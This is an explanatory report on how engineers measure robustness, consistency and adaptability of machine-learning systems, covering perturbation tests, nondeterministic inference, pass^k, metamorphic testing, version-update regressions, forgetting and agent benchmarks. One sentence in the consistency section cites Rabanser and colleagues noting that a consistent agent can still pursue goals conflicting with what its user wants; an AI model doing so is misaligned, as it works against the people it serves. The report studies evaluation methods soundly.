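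About 2,000 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. For each of the eight changes, five people judged each of 1,000 altered photographs and five judged each original. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by the size of the change and looked for the point where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount.

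They did this twice, once for each of two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on images altered within the human limit as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to give the same answer for the altered image as for the original, at least as often as it does when the alteration is minimal. The second requirement tests consistency, so it needs no correct labels.

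People's limits for accuracy and for agreement with answers for the original images were sometimes far apart. With frost, accuracy held up to 0.84 on the scale and agreement up to 0.91. With contrast, accuracy held up to 0.77 but agreement only up to 0.28, so people began to give different answers long before they became less accurate overall.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements at 95% confidence, but a model could fail with only a small loss of accuracy. ResNet50, for example, recognised cars with 99.53% accuracy in the original images and 99.08% in noisy ones. The loss was 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61, so its upper bound was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points. To pass, a model needed an upper bound of zero or less. A model with the same standard error and no loss would also have failed, because its upper bound would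 have been about 1 point.

The comparison was more lenient towards people than towards the models. The limit for people was the point where a drop in performance became statistically detectable, so smaller drops were treated as no drop, whereas the models had to be shown to have no drop. A requirement that allowed a small stated loss, such as 2 points, would be fairer, and ResNet50 would have met it for noise.

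The rankings are more informative than the failures. Under JPEG compression, one of seven CIFAR-10 models ranked second at keeping its answers correct but last at keeping them unchanged. Some models also ranked lower in these tests than on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C, partly because those benchmarks contain many mild changes and few of the severe ones that people tolerate.

The limits don't transfer to other kinds of image. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 with ImageNet photographs but 0.61 with the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras. A glance of a fifth of a second is also shorter than a driver normally gets, and a carmaker may want a detector to outperform people, particularly at night. But the method gives an engineer a reason for the number in the requirement.

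### Rewording a question

Text has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The usual perturbation set for a language model consists of rewordings that don't change the correct answer, which someone has to verify.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on school science questions and reworded versions of them. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the reworded questions. Qwen's accuracy, for example, fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set. The models wrote the rewordings themselves, so part of the drop may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning.

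Rewording the answer options can also lower accuracy. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers reworded only the wrong options. Accuracy on the easier science questions fell by about 12% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 13% for models with 3 and 8 billion. The researchers conclude that many errors in multiple-choice tests are mismatches of phrasing, and that the scores understate the models' knowledge. But the new wording could also have made the wrong options more tempting, in which case the original scores overstated that knowledge.

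The same study found that when the prompt contained no worked examples, the models failed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open-ended form. Putting English labels such as "Question:" around a question in another language lowered the probabilities that the models assigned to the first words of their completions. The researchers therefore switched to labels in the question's own language and included five worked examples in every prompt. This makes the scores easier to compare but removes a variation that real users would introduce.

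Testing robustness to noisy context requires a separate perturbation set. For the invoice assistant from the earlier example, a tester could put a page of delivery terms in front of each invoice and check whether the assistant still reads the total correctly. The added text must be irrelevant to the answer, since a page that mentioned a discount, for example, would change the task.

Memorisation could explain these losses, since a model that saw the test questions during training would do better on the original wording than on any other. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared each model's score on the original questions with its scores on 1,000 random selections of paraphrases. More models tended to do better with the original wording on older benchmarks, which have had more time to enter training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and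 not statistically significant. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording turns some wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse, which memorisation alone can't explain.

In open-ended tasks, rewording a prompt can shift scores by more than the differences a tester hopes to measure. *AlienBench* (2026) scores models' descriptions of life on another planet by how far that life departs from familiar forms. One model averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Some of that spread is chance, because each wording had only ten responses.

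Most published figures are averages over rewordings, and the worst case can be much lower. A model that answers 90% of rewordings correctly would get all ten rewordings of a question right only 35% of the time if its failures were independent. Failures probably cluster on hard questions, so a tester has to ask each question in several ways and group the results by question to find the true figure. The science-question experiments also used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their results show that rewording can lower scores by several points, but are poor estimates of the effect on the much larger models that companies now deploy.

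Researchers have begun to apply formal verification to text on a small scale. One problem set in the 2026 competition concerns classifiers that recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, or asks for medical advice. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing them all. A tool then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers many points that correspond to no sentence, and it doesn't cover rewordings outside the box.

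### Does robustness carry over from one test to another?

The main objection to all these tests is that passing one is weak evidence of passing the others. Good evidence supports this objection. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on images with random noise kept 99% of its correct answers under that kind of noise but almost none under strong attacks. *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 points across ten models between the result of a standard test, which uses one way of measuring the size of a change, and the worst result over several ways. The thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) cites earlier findings that robustness to artificial changes doesn't necessarily bring robustness to natural ones.

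A worst-case guarantee for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value also covers all random noise within that limit. But no amount of success on random noise rules out a rare combination of pixel changes that makes the model fail.

Some robustness extends beyond the kinds and sizes of change a model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on random noise of up to 12% of the pixel range, up from 3% in the earlier comparison. The network trained against attacks kept 95% of its correct answers, compared with 47% for the ordinary network and 70% for the one trained on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had defeated still gave substantial protection against common perturbations. So a method that scores zero in a worst-case test may still help against ordinary damage.

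The comparison in *PRBench* is less favourable to attack training than it looks, because its noise scores count only images that the model classified correctly before the noise. The attack-trained network was right about 83.8% of clean images, against 94.9% for the ordinary one. Multiplying each by the share of answers kept gives a rough total, which ignores any wrong answers that the noise happened to correct:

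| Network's training | Correct under 3% noise | Correct under 12% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 45% |
| Random noise | 93% | 66% |
| Attacks | 84% | 80% |

The ordinary network is the better choice for mild noise, although the attack-trained network kept a larger share of its correct answers. The attack-trained network is clearly the best under heavy noise. Which network is "more robust" depends on the amount of noise in the specification and on whether the score includes images that the model got wrong before any noise was added.

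Transfer is least dependable when the new condition resembles nothing in the set. Reflective strips on a pedestrian change some pixels far more than any standard attack is allowed to, and no blur or frost filter reproduces their effect. Hu and colleagues' method would also miss them because it alters the picture, not the scene, even though people can easily see someone in reflective clothing. The 2022 thesis calls testing a classifier on every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, because nobody can formally describe them all. Engineers have to find such conditions by studying where the system will be used, as Kidd and Spivey did when they dressed the dummy in clothing that people wear beside a road at night.

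## Measuring behavioural consistency

To measure consistency, a tester can repeat a request, change it in a way that should have a known effect, retrain the model, or replace the model with a newer version.

### The same request, repeated

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text.

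In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

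The variation starts with rounding. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 because it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly change the token probabilities for one user's request. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

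Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, doesn't solve this, because the seed controls the sampling of tokens but doesn't affect the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

The remedy slows the server. With a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers of the serving software SGLang later cut the overhead to about 34%. One user's need for deterministic output may also slow other users' requests. In an *LLM-42* (2026) experiment, a server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests,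 but only about 415 when one of the 11 required deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. *LLM-42* proposes generating all text at full speed and, only for requests that need determinism, checking the text with deterministic calculations and redoing any part that differs. Even with deterministic calculations, outputs are certain to match only on the same model, software and type of device, as *DiFR* (2025) notes.

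Whether a product needs this depends on what counts as a match. Two of the 1,000 Feynman answers, picked at random, would be identical at most 7.8% of the time, because no single answer made up more than 7.8% of the total. They would word the birthplace identically 98.4% of the time (0.992² + 0.008²), and they would never disagree about the birthplace itself, since Queens is part of New York City. An engineer trying to reproduce a bug may need identical text, but a reader who wants to know where Feynman was born does not.

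### When every run has to succeed

For an agent that issues refunds, the important match is between outcomes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The older and similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds:

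pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. Both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 54%. Both fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 96%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | Chance that two runs of a task have the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | 82% |
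| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Most buyers would prefer the agent in the second row, because they can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks in a single run, but its average chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task (pass^8) was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had had a 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent had always succeeded on some tasks and never on others. So GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which had three attempts at each of 48 analytical tasks. The model got every decision right in all three attempts on 31% of the tasks, and in at least one attempt on 54%.

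Pass^k measures both consistency and ability, because it requires success. *SEATauBench* (2026) tries to separate the two by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. For k = 8, this ratio is 48% for the first agent in the table above and 100% for the second. But the ratio still depends heavily on ability, since an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores below 1%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a score that counts an agent as fully consistent on a task if it always succeeds or always fails.

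The estimate also depends on how the tester runs the trials. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas are valid only when earlier attempts do not affect later ones. If an agent cancels an order in one run and nobody restores the database, the next run is a different task.

The choice of formula affects the score too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, also gives a simpler version, (c/n)ᵏ. For a task with 18 successes in 20 runs, the simpler version gives a pass^8 of 43%, while the *τ-bench* formula gives 35%. The simpler version overestimates pass^k on average, so scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

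### Relations between answers

Measuring pass^k requires a way to recognise success, which testers often lack. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how outputs relate to one another. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces it to a 1998 technical report from Hong Kong and gives a simple example: a program that squares numbers should return the same result for x and −x, whatever that result is. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

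if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂), then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where Rᵢ is a relation between two inputs and Rₒ is the relation that should hold between the outputs. For the invoice assistant, changing the order of the items should leave the total unchanged, and adding an untaxed item for £50 should raise it by £50.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 judged whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original sentences but said the conclusion followed when the tester paraphrased them. Across 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The highest rate was for a test that swapped two people or things in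 an asymmetric relationship, such as parent and child, and checked that the model reversed its answer.

The researchers had chosen data with known answers, so they could see what the method missed:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The tests flagged only about 10 in 37 of the original answers that were wrong, because a model that misunderstands a sentence often misunderstands the paraphrase in the same way. But the tests also found problems in about 11% of cases where the original answer was right and the model would have passed an ordinary test.

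Many of the violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined 937 by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Sometimes the paraphrase had changed the meaning, and sometimes the comparison program scored two acceptable answers as different. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so the 18% is a poor guide to how often today's models would fail.

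Terragni recommends that developers write five to ten relations for their own product and rerun them whenever the model or the prompt changes. This is probably the best use of the method. A violation rate that rises from 12% to 20% after an update is worth investigating even if some violations are false alarms, because the same tests produced false alarms before the update too.

Engineers can combine such relations with ordinary tests in a behavioural test suite. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues designed the best-known example, CheckList, for language software (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020). The tester lists abilities the software needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The results below are for Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative, as it was in late 2019.

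| Kind of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance: a change that should have no effect | Replacing one place name with another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" should not make the text more positive | 34.6% |

Models at the time matched human accuracy on standard benchmarks for such tasks. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These failure rates are now out of date, but the approach is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies this kind of software testing to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

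### Retraining with a different seed

Testing one trained model doesn't show how another will behave, even if their training differs only in the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 this way. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary test were not reliably the best on damaged images, so a developer could not have used the ordinary scores to choose among them.

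Pairs of copies also disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which show everyday objects in unusual settings. Some of that increase is expected, because the copies classified only 26% of the ObjectNet images correctly, and two models that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. The choice of random seed may therefore determine whether the model works well in new conditions. Misleading training data cause a different problem. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and a second training run on the same photographs would probably have produced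 the same fault.

The same problem affected a medical system intended for clinics. The researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the seed in the last stage of training. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007).

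A hospital should therefore test the exact model it will use, on its own cameras, and test again if the developer retrains it. A developer can also train several copies and keep the one that performs best on images from unfamiliar cameras. The developer should then score that copy on new images, because it may have done well on the first set partly by luck.

### What an update breaks

Most users encounter inconsistency when a company replaces a model with a new version. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) studied these flips in image classifiers.

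Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count flips as a share of the cases that the old model got right:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right).

Suppose the old model is wrong on 10% of cases, the new one on 8%, and both on the same 4%. The update then breaks 4% of cases, and since the old model was right on 90%, the rate is 4/90, or 4.4%. In one real case, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, to a question about the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 answered the howler monkey.

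In the best-known study of changes between versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were prime, so guessing would get about 50% right. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

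Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of Rabanser's co-authors, argued that the study had measured a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many people took it to prove. The details mostly support them. The prompt told the model to think step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it usually replied with only "No", and it called nearly every number composite. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, so about three quarters of the original drop came from the June version ignoring the instruction. A different prompt might have restored the lost accuracy, although the study doesn't establish that. Even so, the service had stopped working for customers whose software depended on the old prompt.

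When each version of a model is run only once, random variation can look like an effect of the update. To distinguish the two, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested successive versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Success rates rose by more than random variation would explain on 306 questions and fell by more than that on 254. Qwen3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, differences that the overall score does not show.

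Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and concluded that chance could account for the 254 deteriorations. This seems too cautious. Swapping the labels on a question turns a deterioration into an improvement of the same size. Shuffling the labels on the 560 changed questions would therefore give about 280 of each, which is consistent with Cacioli's upper limit for chance of 299. The test shows only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations. The typical changed question went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, or the reverse, which random variation between runs would rarely produce.

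For the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, Cacioli also compared single runs at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions whose results changed, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The counts for this pair are less trustworthy because the paper reports 426 changed questions in one place and figures that add up to 591 in another.

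Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained the new model partly to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to examples the old model had classified correctly. Imitating a group of models reduced flips further without lowering accuracy. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes later methods that mix the two versions' predictions or use the old model to choose among the new version's candidate answers. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small added component, to make the new version more compatible with the old one. This reduced flips by up to about 40% and worked best when the two versions were similar in accuracy.

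A company could also keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with five updates to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. In the other two, using the old model corrected some flips but lost a similar number of improvements.

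Flips are hard to predict. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82–85% of the time when Sheng and Lu considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the figure dropped to 59–63%, where 50% is chance. Low confidence suggests that the new model may be wrong, but the old model may have been wrong too, in which case there is no flip.

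### Agreement with a specification

De Martino and Palomba's "Behavioral" requirement concerns whether a system behaves as someone has said it should. D'Amour and colleagues call an explicit statement of expected behaviour a "contract" if a test can prove it false. For example, "the assistant never refunds an order without the customer's confirmation" is specific enough to be a contract, while "the assistant is helpful with refunds" is too vague.

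*τ-bench* tests agents against written rules of this kind. In one example, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent has to refuse the change and offer instead to cancel the booking and make a new one. A program then compares the final database with the only outcome that the rules and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the agent gave the customer all the required information. The wording of the conversation can vary.

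Checking only the outcome can miss a policy violation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without asking for the confirmation the policy requires and still pass, because the database ends up in the correct state. To catch this, a tester has to inspect the sequence of the agent's actions. The specification can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. An agent that followed the policy perfectly could fail such a task every time.

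### When consistency is a fault

A system can also be consistently wrong. On 18 tasks of another kind in *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every task, so there was no gap between its best and worst results. Rabanser and colleagues add that a consistent agent can still pursue goals that conflict with what its user wants. An update that never changed an answer would keep every mistake, so the methods for reducing negative flips are meant to preserve only the old model's correct answers.

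Removing randomness can raise a consistency score without improving the system. If the developer of the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task fixed all its random choices, then on exactly repeated inputs it would always succeed on about 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Its pass^8 would rise from 43% to about 90%, but it would make as many mistakes as before. Customers rarely phrase a request in exactly the same way twice, so they may notice no difference. *τ-bench* partly guards against this by having a language model play the customer, so the conversation varies between runs.

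Variation between attempts is useful for some tasks. If a programmer has tests that reliably recognise correct code, an agent that solves each problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of producing at least one working solution in eight independent attempts. An agent that always solves the same 30% of problems gains nothing from repeated attempts. Yao and colleagues therefore associate pass@k with discovering solutions and pass^k with work such as customer service.

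Creative work also calls for variety, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest excluding the similarity of an agent's steps from its consistency score for open-ended tasks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference in general, which is too sweeping because some developers need to reproduce failures exactly. A requirement can instead specify which properties of the output must stay the same. A tool that suggests product names should offer different names each time, but every name should obey the customer's length limit and avoid existing trademarks.

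## Measuring flexibility and controlling change

Sometimes a system has to change its behaviour to keep working. If a supplier redesigns its invoices or a car moves to a foggier region, a system that behaves as before may fail repeatedly. How much data, time or money the adjustment takes depends mainly on which part of the system has to change.

### Four ways to adjust

The fastest way to adjust a model is to put new information in its context, which is the text or images it receives with a request. The invoice assistant in the earlier example learned from three corrections this way. A developer can undo the adjustment by deleting the text. But the adjustment is also lost if the software drops the text to save space, and one mistaken correction can make the assistant misread later invoices.

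A model can also adjust some of its weights during use, without anyone labelling the new inputs. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Tent* (2021). Their method takes a batch of new images and alters the settings that rescale signals between the network's layers, so that the network becomes more confident in its answers. It measures doubt by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

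where p is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. With natural logarithms, a 60–40 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Confident answers are usually more accurate than hesitant ones, so reducing entropy on foggy images often improves accuracy. But it can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer. A detector that answered "no pedestrian" with certainty for every image would have an entropy of zero, which is the best possible score. Developers need at least a few labelled images to notice such a collapse.

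Some tasks supply a few solved examples, which makes this kind of adjustment safer. In the visual puzzles of the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, a system sees several pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that connects them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that systems trained on a single puzzle while solving it can outperform pretrained models.

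Fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on new data, while retraining runs the training procedure again. Both usually need labelled examples of the new conditions, which may take days or weeks to collect. Either method can also break behaviour that used to work, so the developer needs test data from both the old and new conditions.

Replacing the whole component is normally the slowest option because the new model needs a full set of tests, and other software may depend on undocumented behaviour of the old one. But if the developer has already tested a substitute, the switch can take less than a second, as with the car that carries a separate detector for fog.

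### Measuring gains and losses

The simplest measure divides the performance regained by the budget. Detector A in the earlier fog example went from 60% to 94% after training on 500 foggy images, or 6.8 points per 100 images. This average can mislead because the first images usually help most. If A had reached 80% after 100 images, it would have gained 20 points from the first 100 and only 14 from the next 400. The number of images a system needs to reach a required level is often a more useful measure. A measure of speed should also include the time spent collecting labels and testing the result, which may be much longer than the training time.

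These measures don't show what happened to the system's older abilities. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposes a way to track them. The developer trains a model on T tasks in sequence and tests it on all T tasks after training on each one. Let Rᵢⱼ be the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i, and let bⱼ be the accuracy of an untrained model on task j.

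Backward transfer is the average effect of later training on earlier tasks:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_Tⱼ − Rⱼⱼ), for j from 1 to T − 1.

Forward transfer is the average benefit of earlier training for tasks that the model has not yet trained on:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (Rⱼ₋₁,ⱼ − bⱼ), for j from 2 to T.

A hypothetical classifier labels each image as containing a pedestrian or not. Half the images contain one, so an untrained model gets about 50% right.

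| Training so far | Accuracy in clear weather | Accuracy in fog | Accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clear weather | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| Clear weather, then fog | 85% | 94% | 70% |
| Clear weather, then fog, then snow | 80% | 84% | 93% |

Forward transfer is (10 + 20)/2, or 15 points. Training on clear weather gave the classifier a 10-point head start in fog, and training on both gave it a 20-point head start in snow. Backward transfer is (−15 − 10)/2, or −12.5 points, because each new round of training made the classifier less accurate on the weather it had learned before. Its final average accuracy is 85.7%. A developer who tested each new model only on the latest weather would have seen 95%, 94% and 93%, and might have concluded that almost nothing was wrong.

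Forgetting, another common measure, is the drop from the model's best accuracy on a task to its final accuracy. Here it is also 12.5 points, because the model did best on each earlier task immediately after training on it. The two measures differ if later training first improves accuracy on an earlier task and then reduces it.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting is an extreme version of the losses in this table. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce errors on the current examples, without protecting the weights needed for earlier tasks.

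In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), Van de Ven and Tolias divided the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another, without returning to earlier pairs. The network then had to identify which of the ten digits an image showed. It got about 20% right, which is what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits. The same network got about 98% right when it trained on all ten digits together.

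A method that discouraged changes to important weights did no better than ordinary training. Mixing in images of the earlier digits that a second network generated raised accuracy to about 91%. But ordinary training scored above 80% when the researchers told the network which pair a digit belonged to, so that it only had to choose between two. A forgetting score therefore means little without a description of the test.

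A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They trained a network to tell apart two of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, tested it on new images of the same two, and then repeated this with one pair after another, keeping the network's weights each time. Its accuracy was 89% on an early pair but 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's.

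Dohare and colleagues never retested old pairs, so forgetting can't explain the decline. They chose the pairs at random, so the later ones were no harder on average. The network had therefore become worse at learning. They found that resetting a small share of its least-used units throughout training prevented the decline.

A component that retrains every night from the previous night's weights could suffer from both problems. Two thousand nightly updates would take more than five years, but the number of updates in this experiment is a poor guide to how soon another model would decline. A developer can check by occasionally training a fresh model on the same data. If the fresh model learns the new conditions better, the old one has probably lost plasticity. Training a fresh model every time would avoid the problem but cost more and require the developer to keep the old data.

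### An assistant whose surroundings change

Tests of an agent's flexibility often check whether it notices a change and revises its plan. Meta researchers proposed the Gaia2 benchmark for this in *ARE* (2025), and Froger, Andrews and colleagues reported fuller results in *Gaia2* (2026). The agent works on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The simulated clock keeps running while the agent thinks, and messages can arrive at any time.

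Each of five core groups contains 160 scenarios and tests mainly one ability. In one adaptability scenario, the user has arranged to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time or property. A program checks every action that changes something, such as sending a message, against the actions the scenario requires. The program agreed with human judges on 98% of 450 test runs.

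A separate noise group adds random tool failures, changes to the required tool-calling format, and irrelevant emails to 160 of the core scenarios. Measuring the effect of this noise requires scores on the same scenarios without it. The paper doesn't report these, but the average over the five core groups is a reasonable substitute if the 160 scenarios are representative of those groups.

| Model | Adaptability | Noise | Average of core groups | Approximate loss from noise |
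|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 40.4% | 35.4% | 48.2% | 13 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 42.1% | 31.2% | 40.1% | 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 20.4% | 28.0% | 8 points |
| Kimi K2 | 24.0% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 2 points |

GPT-5 had the best score under noise, which made it the most useful model in those conditions, but it also lost the most performance, so it was not the most robust by that measure. Gemini scored slightly higher than Kimi under noise but lower on adaptability, which suggests that the noise and adaptability tests measure partly different things. They also overlap, because an agent can cope with a changed tool format only by adjusting how it calls the tool.

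Claude's 1.7-point lead over GPT-5 in adaptability could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is at least 3.2 points. That minimum assumes that the 480 runs per model (three per scenario) are independent.

The adaptability score is also an imperfect measure of flexibility. In the example, the user warns the agent that the friend may suggest a change and explains what to do, so the agent is following an instruction rather than handling a surprise. And the score counts successes after the change, but not how often the agent would have succeeded if nothing had changed. Running each scenario with and without the friend's reply would separate the difficulty of adapting from the difficulty of the task.

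In scenarios with deadlines, GPT-5 at high effort scored zero because its reasoning took too long. When Froger and colleagues paused the clock during its reasoning, it scored 34.4%. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are outdated estimates of what agents can do, but buyers still have to ask whether an agent can adjust in time.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of how efficiently an agent learns something new. The agent plays simple two-dimensional games without instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take, so agents that learn from less experience of each game score higher.

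The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses two test setups. In the standard setup, every model has the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, officially the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

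The choice of setup made a large difference to the results for recent models, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize's *Results* show:

| Model | Release | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

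ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Claude without naming the setup. This is probably the adapted score, because it is well above the model's standard score. The order of the first two models, Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra, depends on the setup.

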